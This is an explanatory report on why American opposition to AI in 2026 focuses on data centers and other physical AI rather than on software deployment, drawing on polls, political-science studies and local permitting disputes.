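# Why backlash targets physical AI more than invisible software deployment

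## The claim and the terms it uses

Public opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States has centered on data centers, the warehouse-like buildings full of servers where companies train and run AI systems. Robotaxis (self-driving taxis) and robots have also drawn protests. Software that takes over part of people's work has spread with far fewer public confrontations. The usual explanation is that visible things attract blame, and that things that need a site also need permission, which opponents can contest.

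A planning meeting in Opelika, Alabama, on November 17, 2026, is a fair example of these confrontations. The city's nine-member planning commission was considering a proposal to rezone 519 acres of undeveloped land for industrial use, with data centers among 21 possible uses. At least 150 people came. According to Raw Story's *'Is this America?'* (2026), which relays reporting by AL.com, the chair threatened to clear the room if the applause continued, and when it did, police officers ushered the residents out for about four minutes. Speakers raised water use, the power grid, noise and the number of jobs a data center would really bring. The developer had no data center deal pending but said it was pursuing one. The commission recommended the rezoning, with limits on height and noise, and the proposal went to the city council, which could still reject it. Similar meetings were already familiar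 by the start of the year, when Levy (2026), in *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain*, described once-sleepy municipal boards in farming towns and suburbs facing rooms full of angry residents.

In an office setting, by comparison, the ride-hailing company Uber cut 10% of its customer service jobs on July 22, 2026. *Uber cuts 10% of customer service jobs to 'embrace' AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that a vice president explained the decision to her division in a memo, and that a spokesperson said the company wanted to simplify operations, strengthen in-person collaboration and "continue to embrace AI". The cut did not require a public hearing where customers could object.

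The Uber case is more complicated than replacing people with software, since the memo described building an organization to "layer AI on", and some of the cut was ordinary reorganization. It also isn't typical. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm Gartner in which only 21% of 275 service and support leaders said their organizations had reduced the number of human agents because of AI. Some companies also reverse course. The Swedish payments company Klarna resumed recruiting human service staff after its chief executive conceded that it had relied too heavily on a chatbot. Klarna's reversal became public, but Lucy Beaumont of the assessment firm SHL observes in KSL's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts* that companies don't always announce such reversals. Outsiders may therefore not hear about either the adoption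 or the reversal.

### Three claims in one

The explanation contains three claims, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

The attention claim is that visible things attract more blame. Someone worried about losing their job can picture a windowless building behind a fence much more easily than a model answering support tickets, so they direct their anger about AI as a whole at the building.

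The access claim concerns permission. A data center developer usually needs a zoning decision and a grid connection, and often wants a tax agreement. Bodies that meet in public and answer to voters make many of those decisions. A company that wants an AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) signs a contract with a supplier and switches the agent on.

The claimed consequence is that resistance slows AI unevenly, so the parts that need land or public roads fall behind while software carries on at the pace its makers and buyers choose.

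One of these claims could be true while another is false. Residents might hate robotaxis in a city with no legal power over them, in which case the attention claim holds but the protest changes nothing. Residents might fight a data center for the same reasons they would fight a quarry, with little concern about AI, in which case only the access claim holds. Or towns might refuse many data centers out of real anger at AI, and developers might build the same capacity two counties away. The distinction matters in practice because a developer can respond to a dispute about noise and electric bills with quieter fans and a price guarantee, but those offers don't address an objection to AI itself.

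### Terms

Physical AI here means the parts of AI that occupy public or contested space: data centers, driverless vehicles and robots. Engineers often use the term only for machines that sense and move, but this report uses it more broadly because the main example in the argument is the data center. Software deployment means putting an AI system to use on existing computers and networks, with no new object for the public to see.

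A veto point is a stage in a decision at which some person or body can stop or delay a project. The Opelika council is one. Voters in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, became another in November 2026, when nearly 77% of them approved a ban on large data centers, as Tom's Guide's *A town of 6,600 people* recounts. A refusal at a veto point may not be final. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, voted against a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued the township of 3,000 people and obtained a settlement that let the project go ahead. Schneier and Sanders (2026) use this case in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* to show how well-funded projects get past local refusals. A moratorium is a temporary legal halt to accepting or approving a kind of project, so a council can use one to block every applicant at once.

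Preemption occurs when a higher level of government removes a lower level's power to regulate something. If a state legislature reserves the rules on driverless cars to a state agency, a city council that objects to the cars cannot regulate them. Preemption is relevant to the access claim because it removes the local veto point without changing how visible the object is.

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. It depends on chips and on the buildings and electricity needed to run them, so zoning boards can affect it. A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far greater AI capability within months or a year or two. At that speed, the length of a permit fight matters in itself.

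### Inputs and applications

Data centers and robotaxis are both physical AI, but a robotaxi is one application, which uses AI to carry passengers. Data centers are an input to nearly all AI software, including chatbots, coding agents, and the models that robotaxi developers train before putting a car on the road. A data center may also have nothing to do with AI. Axios' *The data center fight is heating up. Here's how they work* (2026) reports that the United States has at least 4,000 data centers, with about 3,000 under construction or planned, and that they carry people's everyday internet use.

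If a city bans robotaxis from its streets, the operator can't serve residents from somewhere else, because the car has to be where the passenger is. The ban therefore prevents robotaxi service in the city, but it changes nothing else about AI there.

Now suppose the city refuses a data center. Its residents lose no AI service, because their requests travel over the network to servers elsewhere. The developer may build in another town instead, which would leave the total supply of compute unchanged or only delay it. Refusals affect AI only when there are enough of them to leave developers with less compute than they would otherwise have had. The shortage then leads to higher prices, tighter usage limits or postponed training runs for everyone who uses compute, including for software that nobody protested against.

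This complicates the consequence claim. Opposition to robotaxis could slow robotaxis without affecting office software, which is the uneven result the claim predicts. Opposition to data centers will either do little, because developers relocate, or slow physical and software uses together. Opposing a data center is therefore one of the few ways local residents could slow software they never see.

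The claim is limited to "nearly all AI software" because some models run on people's own devices. Schneier and Sanders point out that Apple and Google both support running models on phones, and that skilled users shrink open-weight models (those anyone can download) to fit their own computers. A shortage of data centers would not stop a model already on someone's laptop, though its developer would normally have needed a data center to train it. Schneier and Sanders also suggest that the data center boom may come to look like the fiber-optic bubble of the early 2000s, as demand moves to smaller models. That is a conjecture, and the companies are betting heavily against it. By the same essay's figure, US firms are spending about three-quarters of a trillion dollars on data center infrastructure this year.

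### Who has made the claim

Most published versions of the claim emphasize attention. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes data centers as "the most visible manifestation of AI" and therefore a proxy for what citizens think of AI itself. It also quotes a Vox headline, "Americans don’t know how to fight AI. So they’re fighting data centers". The headline makes a similar point, but it attributes the backlash to the lack of any other way to fight AI, which belongs to the access claim. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* presents the buildings as a "physical symbol" of wider anxiety, based on a poll in which few opponents knew of a data center near their home. The pollster, Milltown Partners, advises leading AI labs. Lauren Weinstein, who writes for the PRIVACY Forum mailing list, argues in *Why data centers are such a potent symbol*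 (2026) that data centers are potent symbols because they are "very PHYSICAL", enormous and ringed with barbed wire.

The fullest statement of the attention claim is Fast Company Middle East's *The real reason people hate AI data centers so much*, by a journalist and photographer who had watched neighbors in the San Francisco Bay Area collect more than 18,000 signatures against a data center on a former golf course. The writer argues that a smartphone is easy to photograph, and easy to ban from a school or shut in a signal-blocking bag, but there is so little in AI to photograph that the data center has to stand for it. The writer adds that the American heartland is full of ugly warehouses and logistics centers that do not prompt tens of thousands of people to sign petitions. This comparison is suggestive, but it is one writer's impression, and data centers differ from warehouses in how much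 electricity they use as well as in their connection to AI. The writer also mentions San Francisco's Waymo cars as something a photographer can easily find, which complicates the claim that data centers are AI's only tangible form, since AI drives those cars.

Lila Shroff, writing in The Atlantic, states the access claim most plainly. According to The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI’s advance?*, she argues that opponents may be unable to stop the AI company Anthropic from distributing its model Claude, but they can raise concerns about new construction at a city council meeting. The Week also cites Astra Taylor and Saul Levin, who argued in The Guardian that a local fight over land use can be a way to oppose "job-eating algorithms" and autonomous weapons. In their account, protesters choose their target with some deliberation, rather than directing their anxiety about software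 at whatever building is nearest.

In another version of the claim, people focus on the data center because it is a physical thing they can hope to act against, and that hope gives it salience (how readily people notice a thing and keep it in mind when they judge or vote). If so, visibility and permission are harder to separate than the three-part division suggests, and an object that nobody could hope to stop would eventually attract less attention and less anger.

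Sources disagree widely about the consequences of this opposition. Axios makes the strong claim that rising opposition "could pose an existential threat to AI's growth". Schneier and Sanders grant that opposing the building may feel like the only tangible way to register a grievance about AI, but argue that the companies can withstand losing many proposals. They say opponents have the most success against speculative, early-stage schemes that had poor prospects anyway. They suspect that the industry would rather argue about construction than about how its products enter law, medicine and teaching, but they offer no direct evidence that any company thinks this way.

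Some observers doubt that symbolism explains much of the backlash. Alli Finn of the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry, says in The New Republic's *Data Centers Are the Enemy We’ve All Been Waiting For* that the effects on communities are material and often immediate: construction traffic, exhaust from diesel generators, water use, and higher electric bills. Spotlight PA (2026) describes a movement that looks unified from a distance but consists of separate fights, where a community in Virginia may have different reasons from one in California. If so, no single explanation will fit them all.

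### What would count against each part

The attention claim would be weaker if hostility closely followed local burdens, rising with electric bills and generator noise and fading once a developer dealt with them. The same is true if large industrial buildings with no link to AI met the same resistance, or if people who blame AI for lost jobs were just as ready to campaign against employers who buy the software. Hostility doesn't seem to depend on literally seeing a data center. If it did, neighbors would be the most hostile, and polling reported by Axios, including a Pew Research Center finding that living near one makes little difference to people's views, suggests they aren't. The claim therefore has to mean that people can easily picture a data center, wherever they live.

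A useful test of the access claim is to compare equally visible things under different rules. Robotaxis, for example, look the same whether or not a city has the power to regulate them. If opponents did equally well in both kinds of city, the need for permission would not explain their success. The claim would also be weaker if strikes or lawsuits succeeded against software that needs no permit, or if courts and state governments routinely overturned local refusals. Another version of the claim holds that people pay more attention to something when they have some hope of stopping it. This implies that anger at data centers should subside where a state has taken the decision away from its towns, so a rise in anger there would count against it.

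The consequence claim is the hardest to support, because it requires measuring compute that arrived late or never arrived. The tracking project Data Center Watch lists 75 projects as blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, but such counts combine cancellations with postponements. They also don't show whether the developer built elsewhere, or whether the project would have secured financing and power if it hadn't been obstructed. The claim fails if most of the lost capacity reappears at other sites, or if another shortage, such as a shortage of chips, was already limiting AI. The "uneven" part also fails if refusals reduce compute so much that software slows down too.

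## Why visible objects draw blame that software escapes

In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued that members of Congress sometimes vote for policies that cost their constituents money, and that they do so when constituents can't connect the cost to the vote. He called this connection traceability. It requires a citizen to notice an effect, identify a government action that could have caused it, and see what a particular politician contributed to that action. A citizen who can't do all three may be just as badly off but won't know which politician to vote against.

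### Effect, decision and decision-maker

A proposed data center can meet all three conditions before construction starts. Residents see the survey stakes and the rezoning notice, and later the trucks, the generators and the new power line. The government action is listed on a dated agenda. Politicians cast recorded votes, often in front of the people who will live beside the building.

Suppose instead that an insurance company buys an AI agent to process claims. If a claims handler retires and the company doesn't advertise the job, the person who loses out is an applicant who never learns there could have been a vacancy. The purchase is also a private contract, so voters can't point to a government action behind it. They might blame Congress for failing to regulate AI, but if a bill never reaches a vote, no roll call shows which members opposed it. According to the Annenberg Public Policy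 Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 68% of American adults think the government has done too little to regulate AI, but that opinion is hard to turn into a vote against anyone in particular.

Arnold wrote about governments, so his conditions have to be adapted somewhat to cover employers. A laid-off worker knows which company made the decision and can often name the manager, but usually can't establish how much of the decision was due to AI. Uber's memo about its customer service cuts, for example, discussed AI together with ordinary reorganization.

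Arnold also thought that people seldom trace effects unless an instigator, such as an interest group or a rival candidate, points out the connection, and that organizing is easier when the people affected live near one another. Opponents of data centers have both advantages. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that the Stop Data Centers Coalition counts more than 500 participating organizations. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* quotes the president of the League of Conservation Voters on the 2026 Senate race in Ohio. The president said that Senator Jon Husted's vote for tax breaks for data center developers had hurt him and helped his opponent, Sherrod Brown. The league campaigns on environmental issues and has an interest in that interpretation, but its argument has every part of Arnold's chain, including a recorded vote by one named senator.

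Politicians can also break the chain on purpose. Arnold described legislators hiding their part in an unpopular decision, for instance by avoiding a recorded vote. Developers can do something similar with non-disclosure agreements that keep officials from discussing a project. Heatmap (2026) reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois asked his legislature to regulate the industry's use of these agreements. Such secrecy can increase opposition once residents find out. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts about data centers, with more than 100,000 comments, and then grouped opponents' arguments. Disputed siting procedures and secrecy accounted for 34.2% of those arguments, second only to the use of resources.

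Traceability doesn't guarantee that the blame is accurate. A household's electric bill can rise for many reasons, including fuel prices and storm repairs. Data centers are easy to blame, even where their share of the increase is small, because they have public hearings and most other causes don't. The blogger Andy Masley, who has written at length in defense of data centers, cites a widely repeated claim that they had raised electric bills by 267%. By his account, the figure came from the wholesale price at a single point on the grid, near a recently closed nuclear plant in New York, and politicians repeated it as if it described household bills.

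### Tolls and wind turbines

Arnold's theory is plausible, but it is hard to test by comparing data centers with AI agents, because the two differ in so many ways. The economist Amy Finkelstein found a case where almost nothing changed except how much people noticed the tolls they paid. In "E-ZTax" (2009), she studied American toll roads, bridges and tunnels that introduced electronic tags, so drivers no longer had to stop and hand over cash. She collected decades of toll records from more than 100 facilities. Because the facilities adopted the tags at different times, she could compare toll changes at those that had switched with changes at those that had not.

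Drivers who paid electronically were much less aware of what they paid. Finkelstein estimated that, once electronic collection was well established, tolls were 20% to 40% higher than they would have been with cash. Drivers also became less likely to cut trips when tolls rose, and the timing of toll increases depended less on the election calendar. Cheaper toll collection would not explain these last two changes, which support her view that officials raised tolls because fewer people noticed them.

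The toll study is good evidence for the attention claim because the road and the payer stayed the same. It applies best to small effects of software, such as a slightly longer wait for worse service or slightly fewer job openings, which people may overlook much as drivers with tags overlook the toll. It applies less well to losing a job, because people notice the loss even though they can't clearly see its cause.

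The political scientist Leah Stokes studied the other extreme, where the object is very large and the responsible government is obvious. Her 2016 paper, "Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy", examines Ontario, where a 2009 law promoted wind power and took planning decisions about turbines away from municipalities. Comparing towns with and without turbines is normally misleading, because developers avoid places that are likely to refuse them. Ontario's towns could not refuse, so turbine locations depended more on wind conditions. Stokes compared the same voting precincts across elections and, in a separate analysis, used differences in wind resources to predict which precincts would get turbines.

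The governing Liberal Party lost 4% to 10% of the vote in precincts near turbines, and the effect extended about three kilometers. Voters punished only the level of government responsible for the policy, which suggests they knew whom to blame and had not just become angrier at politicians in general.

Ontario also counts against the claim that a dispute fades once a local veto is removed. Local councils had lost their veto over wind turbines, yet residents stayed angry and voted on the issue in the provincial election. People may still get angry only at things they can hope to stop, since the election gave residents some hope of reversing the policy. Opposition to the turbines was more local than opposition to data centers. The turbines' electoral effect disappeared within a few kilometers, as one would expect if people minded the turbines themselves, whereas hostility to data centers extends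 to people who have never lived near one.

### The National Data Center

In an American dispute of the 1960s, unease about a whole technology centered on one project. *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013) describes how social scientists recommended in 1965 that the federal government create a national data center to store records from various statistical agencies and make them available for research. Computers had made large data sets cheaper to use, and the growing social programs of the time needed evidence. *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* places the plan within President Lyndon Johnson's domestic program and counts four congressional hearings on it and related privacy threats in 1966 and 1967. Congressman Cornelius Gallagher and Senator Edward Long led the 1966 hearings, according to *How "Archive" Became a Verb* (Acker, 2025).

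The law professor Arthur Miller wrote one of the best-known attacks on the plan in The Atlantic in November 1967, warning that a central computer might become "the heart of a government surveillance system" (quoted in Boing Boing's *Dangers of a giant national database*, 2008). People with no obvious interest in statistics also took sides. DatacenterDynamics' *Fifty years of privacy fear* recounts that the Daughters of the American Revolution denounced the plan and Rabbi Norman Lamm called it abhorrent, while a canon at Washington Cathedral preached in its favor. In August 1968 a House subcommittee recommended postponing the center until engineers had worked out how to protect privacy, and the government never built it.

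Miller called the proposals a "lightning rod for the vague feelings of discontent generated by the computer revolution". Federal agencies, banks and credit bureaus were buying computers then too, but none of those purchases became a national cause. The proposed center had a name, official sponsors and a committee that could reject it.

The National Data Center was a plan for combining government records, with no building to photograph. It is often cited to show that people need something physical to be angry at, but it suggests that an identifiable decision can matter more than a visible object. Pooling a government's records on every citizen also creates a real privacy risk, so critics could have objected to the plan on its merits, to computers in general, or to both. The same uncertainty surrounds opposition to data centers now.

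The word "AI" adds to the uncertainty. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, point out that it can refer to a mathematical method, a chatbot, an industry or a machine that does not yet exist, so protesters have no single thing to oppose. The paper describes placards that combine killer robots, surveillance cameras and chatbots' water use. In Montréal, vandals wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, a research institute, rather than on a data center, perhaps because Mila was the AI site they could reach.

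### How opinion moved in 2026

Gallup first asked Americans about local data centers in March 2026. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% opposed building one in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear plant. Gallup has asked about local nuclear plants since 2001, and opposition has never exceeded 63%.

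Many accounts of the backlash cite the 18-point gap between responses to a nuclear plant and a data center, but the gap doesn't show what people objected to. The full questions, published by Gallup (2026), describe the nuclear plant as one of the ways "to provide electricity for the U.S." and the data center as a way to support AI technology. Because the questions mention different purposes, the gap could reflect a dislike of AI, a low opinion of the data center building itself, or the wide appeal of electricity.

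The most striking change came in surveys by Heatmap, a news outlet that covers energy and climate. In August 2025, Americans were split on whether they would support a data center where they lived, according to *The Backlash to the Boom* (Meyer, 2026). Masley reports that when Heatmap's pollster surveyed 4,118 registered voters in late May 2026, support had fallen to 21% and opposition had risen to 71%. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) recorded a similar shift. In December 2025, 47% of Republican-leaning voters supported local construction. By April 2026, 17% to 18% of all voters did.

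Other pollsters found less hostility. The Milltown Partners survey that Axios reported found the least opposition. Opposition also fell short of a majority in a poll that the firm Public First carried out with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants more data centers built. ITIF published the results in *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026). The table shows the results in order, with the share of people who took neither side.

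| Poll | When in 2026 | Support | Oppose | Neither or unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | 21% | 49% | 30% |
| Gallup | March | 27% | 71% | 3% |
| Change Research | April | 17–18% | 73–74% | 8–10% |
| Milltown Partners, via Axios | May | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Heatmap, via Masley | May | 21% | 71% | 8% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | 14% | 61% | 25% |
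| ITIF | August | 26% | 46% | 28% |

The polls disagree partly because they offered different answer choices. Opposition was above 70% in polls where few people took a middle position, and much lower where a quarter or more did. Many of the opponents counted by Gallup and Heatmap may therefore hold the view weakly, although 48% of Gallup's respondents were "strongly opposed", which limits how many. The answer choices can't explain why Milltown found 38% in favor in the same month that Heatmap found 21%. Milltown questioned extra voters in five states with current projects and used online panels, but neither fact obviously accounts for the gap. Comparing one pollster's results over time is safer. Annenberg asked the same question twice, about four months apart, and opposition rose by 12 points.

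By the November 2026 midterm elections, data centers had become an issue for most voters. In the NBC exit poll reported by Nazzaro and Frazin, 76% said they would oppose a new data center in their community, 23% said data centers were "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. The CBS exit poll also found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

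Those answers probably overstate how many votes data centers changed. People can easily tell a pollster that an issue matters without basing their vote on it, and the economy, gas prices and corruption ranked higher. CBS found that most Republicans opposed a local data center and still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the election was a referendum on President Trump and the economy, and that calling it a data center election was "wish-casting". His group has an interest in that view, but the CBS finding on Republican voters fits it.

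### The case that people object to the building

Most opponents talk about the building when asked for their reasons. In an April 2026 Gallup poll that let people explain their position in their own words, half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources, with 18% naming water and 18% naming energy. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 22% mentioned quality of life, 16% pollution, and 14% a generally negative view of AI. Thirteen percent raised a specific concern about AI. Since one person could give several reasons, Masley calculates that between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI.

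Other methods produce the same result. In June 2026 the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), at the University of Virginia, surveyed more than 3,200 adults and found that opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment". When Public First (2026) asked people to choose between competing considerations, respondents concentrated on resources and costs. When they chose among types of data center, water use was the critical factor.

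In the Reddit study by Koyama and colleagues, resource use made up 42.8% of opponents' arguments, and none of the four groups of arguments was about AI itself. That result is weaker than it appears because the researchers instructed the language model to count any post expressing concern about water, electricity, cost or health as opposition, which was bound to place many such posts among the opponents'.

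These concerns have a factual basis. A community that hosts a data center bears the noise and the demand for water and power, while most of the people who use the service live elsewhere. Zweifel-Keegan calls this the "sacrificial lamb problem", a term from a book about an earlier dispute. The problem can cause fierce conflict even when AI isn't involved. Farmers in Minnesota first objected to a high-voltage power line at hearings and through legal complaints. When those failed, they blocked construction with farm machinery and piles of manure. Some of them, calling themselves "bolt weevils", shot out thousands of glass insulators and toppled transmission towers. The state sent in troopers, and the resistance delayed the line for years.

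Power lines give off no smoke, yet in polls they are about as unpopular as coal plants, which pollute the air that neighbors breathe. Data centers now have less local support than coal plants. Of the ten kinds of development besides data centers in the ITIF poll, only "power plant or electric infrastructure" drew nearly as much opposition (33%) as support (35%). People evidently resist large infrastructure for reasons other than a careful estimate of harm. This weakens any argument that opponents of data centers must really be worried about AI because their fears about water are exaggerated, since exaggerated fears are common in disputes over construction.

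Masley makes the fullest argument for taking opponents at their word. He doubts that people are punishing technology companies, because Americans like most of them. Only 5% strongly disapprove of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon, and Amazon's warehouses are among the most popular buildings in the country. He also doubts that AI is the main cause. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since about the time ChatGPT appeared, so it cannot easily explain a collapse in support within months. He thinks years of news coverage convinced people that data centers drain local water and raise bills, so they objected when developers proposed many more.

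Masley believes that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, so he would benefit from concluding that the public agrees with him, but he argues the opposite. However, much of his writing disputes claims about data centers' water and energy use, and he admits that a backlash built on mistaken facts would suit him. He also had to retract a claim that support jumped by 31 points when voters learned that a data center would recycle its water. In fact, 31% of people had become more supportive, by an unknown amount.

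### The case that people object to AI

The best evidence for the other reading is a survey that asked about data centers with different purposes. In August 2026, ITIF and Public First asked 2,007 adults which facilities the country should build more of. For data centers that serve online banking, video streaming and photo storage, 42% were in favor and 24% against. For data centers that train AI models, 31% were in favor and 33% against. Net support, the share in favor minus the share against, was 20 points lower when the question mentioned AI training. Among the youngest adults, it dropped from +16 points to −7.

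The same survey included a question about office space for a new AI laboratory, which needs no cooling towers or substation. Net support was only 5 points, well below that for banking data centers, and the gap is hard to explain by noise or water use. The result also suggests that AI alone doesn't produce most of the hostility, since more people supported the laboratory than opposed it. When asked about a data center with no stated purpose in their own community, 46% were opposed and 26% were in favor.

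Data centers are much less popular than other big, plain buildings. In ITIF's list, a local warehouse had net support of 21 points and a data center had net opposition of 20. Even if nearby land had no other viable use, 49% of respondents would rather leave it empty than have a data center there. Seb Wride, who leads research at Public First, concludes that developers face "an otherwise intangible argument about how fast to move on AI" rather than ordinary resistance to a large building. The survey partly supports that conclusion, but his firm also found that people put resources and costs first, which doesn't fit it well.

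How data centers compare with other facilities in public opinion has also changed. In November 2025, nine months before the ITIF poll, a survey by Harvard's Salata Institute measured support on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centers scored 0.51, between petrochemical plants at 0.37 and car factories at 0.57. A lasting fear of AI does not easily explain this change, because people already feared AI in November 2025.

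Later in 2026, the University of Virginia's institute ran a randomized experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports that people weighed the advantages and drawbacks of the other three but responded to data centers by judging the AI industry as a whole. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than an ordinary poll, but researchers still had to infer what people were judging, and opponents in the institute's own June survey had written mostly about water.

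People also cite AI more often when a survey offers it as an option. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) gave 1,000 people a list of things they might consider. Higher energy or water prices came first, at 58.8%, but 43.7% chose job losses from AI or automation and 36.5% chose AI changing society for the worse. Those shares are well above the 14% to 27% of opponents in Gallup's survey who raised AI unprompted, even though Verasight counted everyone, not just opponents. A list can remind people of a worry they wouldn't have thought to mention, or suggest one they hadn't connected with the data center.

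### Telling the two apart

Several frequently cited figures don't settle the question. Milltown found that only 8% of opponents know of a data center near their home. Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition* (2026) quotes the firm's conclusion that wider concerns about AI, large technology companies and economic fairness matter more than proximity. But few Americans live near a data center, so the share might be just as low among supporters. Milltown also asked people to imagine a data center near their home, and people can dread the noise of one that hasn't been built. The Pew Research Center's finding is more useful because it compares people who live near data centers with everyone else, but it doesn't show whether people elsewhere fear AI or have read alarming stories about water.

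The exit polls have a similar limitation. CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good opposed a local data center, while those who think it will help society were more open to one. This pattern could appear because views of AI shape views of the data center, but also because Democrats are more skeptical of both, or because people who distrust large companies dislike everything those companies make. The NBC figures don't show whether the two views are linked, because they measure opposition and importance without dividing voters by their opinion of AI.

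Compensation is a more direct test, since someone who minds noise or bills should accept it more readily than someone who thinks AI is dangerous. The National Security Institute asked people who didn't support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% would accept only payments above $1 million, as if no realistic payment could meet their objection. The answers are hypothetical, though, and even a person with a principled objection to AI might take $10,000 if the company was going to build anyway.

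The pseudonymous statistics writer Cremieux tested whether arguments about the practical drawbacks and benefits of data centers would raise support for them, and they did so by only a few percentage points. The result suggests that developers can't expect better information alone to win over a hostile town. It doesn't prove, as some commentators concluded, that water and power were never the real objection. People may not believe reassurances about water when the developer benefits from them, and short arguments in surveys rarely change many minds on any subject.

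In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Opposition to a local data center hardly differed, at 64% among nonusers and 60% among heavy users. This small difference is only limited evidence that people object to the building rather than to AI. If people who are pessimistic about AI were 40 points more likely than others to oppose a data center, the 25-point difference in pessimism would produce only a 10-point difference in opposition. Annenberg found a 4-point difference, and with a few hundred people in each group, sampling error could account for the other 6 points. The survey therefore rules out a very close link between the two attitudes, but not a moderate one.

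Wording experiments such as ITIF's can separate the readings better, but they have an important weakness. As Masley notes, people may reasonably assume that an AI data center is far larger than one for bank records, and most of the enormous new ones are for AI. A respondent who rejects the AI data center may therefore be thinking of its power demand. To rule this out, a pollster would have to describe two buildings with the same size, water use and effect on bills, randomly label one as being for AI, and then repeat the experiment with the burdens removed. If the AI label still lowered net support by 20 points, people would clearly be objecting to more than the building itself.

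The timing is the hardest fact to explain if opposition to data centers is really about AI. Between Annenberg's two surveys, that opposition rose from 49% to 61%. The share of people expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error, so a growing fear of AI can't have caused the rise. Public First found that views of the data centers themselves did change, with more Americans seeing them as a drain on resources in July 2026 than in January.

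AI may still have contributed to the opposition. As campaigns and hearings multiplied during 2026, people who already disliked AI may have learned that they could oppose a data center. Their opinion of data centers would then have worsened while their opinion of AI stayed the same, and the connection between the two attitudes should have grown stronger from one survey to the next. If people were responding only to stories about water and electric bills, opposition should have risen about as much among those who are hopeful about AI as among those who dislike it.

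## How local objections stop or delay a data center

On April 7, 2026, the commissioners of Coweta County, Georgia, voted three to two to rezone about 829 acres of rural conservation land for a $17 billion data center campus called Project Sail. Some residents sued to overturn the rezoning, and opponents collected signatures to put it before the county's voters. They needed 10,971, a tenth of the county's active voters, and the election office accepted 11,065. A judge scheduled the election for January 12, 2027, according to UA.News' *Georgia schedules vote on $17 billion data center*, which relays a report by OilPrice. Voters will decide whether to repeal the rezoning and ban data centers from the whole county.

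Project Sail needs more than rezoning. A large data center requires a site, suitable zoning, an approved site plan, water and sewer service, a grid connection and environmental permits, and the developer often wants a tax abatement. Different bodies make these decisions, and opponents can contest most of them.

### From land purchase to tax abatement

The developer must first buy a site or sign a contract to buy it later. No public body has to approve a private land deal, so residents may hear nothing for a long time. In Brighton, Colorado, discussions about a 155-acre campus went back to January 2025. Stacey Baca, a retired television journalist, requested the city's records after learning that the city was seeking expertise on data center noise. According to CBS News' *Colorado city council backs year-long data center moratorium after proposed project withdrawn*, a large crowd came to a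 council meeting, and city leaders announced the same night that the applicant had pulled out.

Some companies withdraw before officials have anything to vote on. Microsoft gave up a 244-acre site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, weeks after residents signed a 2,000-name petition. The village administrator said nobody had filed a formal application, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Cancels 244-Acre Caledonia Data Center*.

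If zoning rules don't allow a data center on a site, the developer asks for a rezoning or a special-use permit, which allows a specific project under conditions. A planning commission usually holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and then the elected council or county board decides. Opponents have the most influence at this stage because elected officials have wide discretion to refuse a rezoning and will face the same residents at the next election.

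In Prosper, Texas, the planning commission voted 7–0 on September 1, 2026, to recommend rejecting a $580 million data center. The developer withdrew the plan later that month, hours before the town council was due to discuss it. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* notes that a revised plan would need a new application, new public notices and another hearing. Project Sail is taking longer to resolve, and its rezoning will have been in doubt for nine months by the time Coweta County votes.

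If the zoning already allows data centers, planners call the use "by right," and no one has to vote on whether a data center belongs there. The developer still needs approval of its site plan, which sets out the buildings, roads, drainage and distance from neighbors. Officials check the plan against written standards and can't easily refuse one that meets them. Opponents can submit comments and press the council to tighten the standards for later applicants.

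A city utility or a regional authority decides whether to provide water and sewer service. Project Sail's developer estimated that the campus would need 9.1 million gallons of water a day, which gives a utility a practical reason to hesitate. The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), a legal analysis written mainly for developers, describes a water and sewer authority that stopped offering service to data centers at the unanimous request of the municipalities that govern it. The analysis suggests that a developer could challenge this, since municipalities can't give an authority powers they don't have themselves.

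The grid connection is usually the slowest stage. The local utility and the regional grid operator study whether the network can carry the load, under rules that a state utility commission helps to set. Rives and Dlin (2026) quote John Ketchum, the head of the power company NextEra Energy, who told analysts that the process takes five to seven years in some areas. New transmission lines for a large campus take five to 15 years to build, by the estimate in Roberts' *What should state policymakers do about data centers?*

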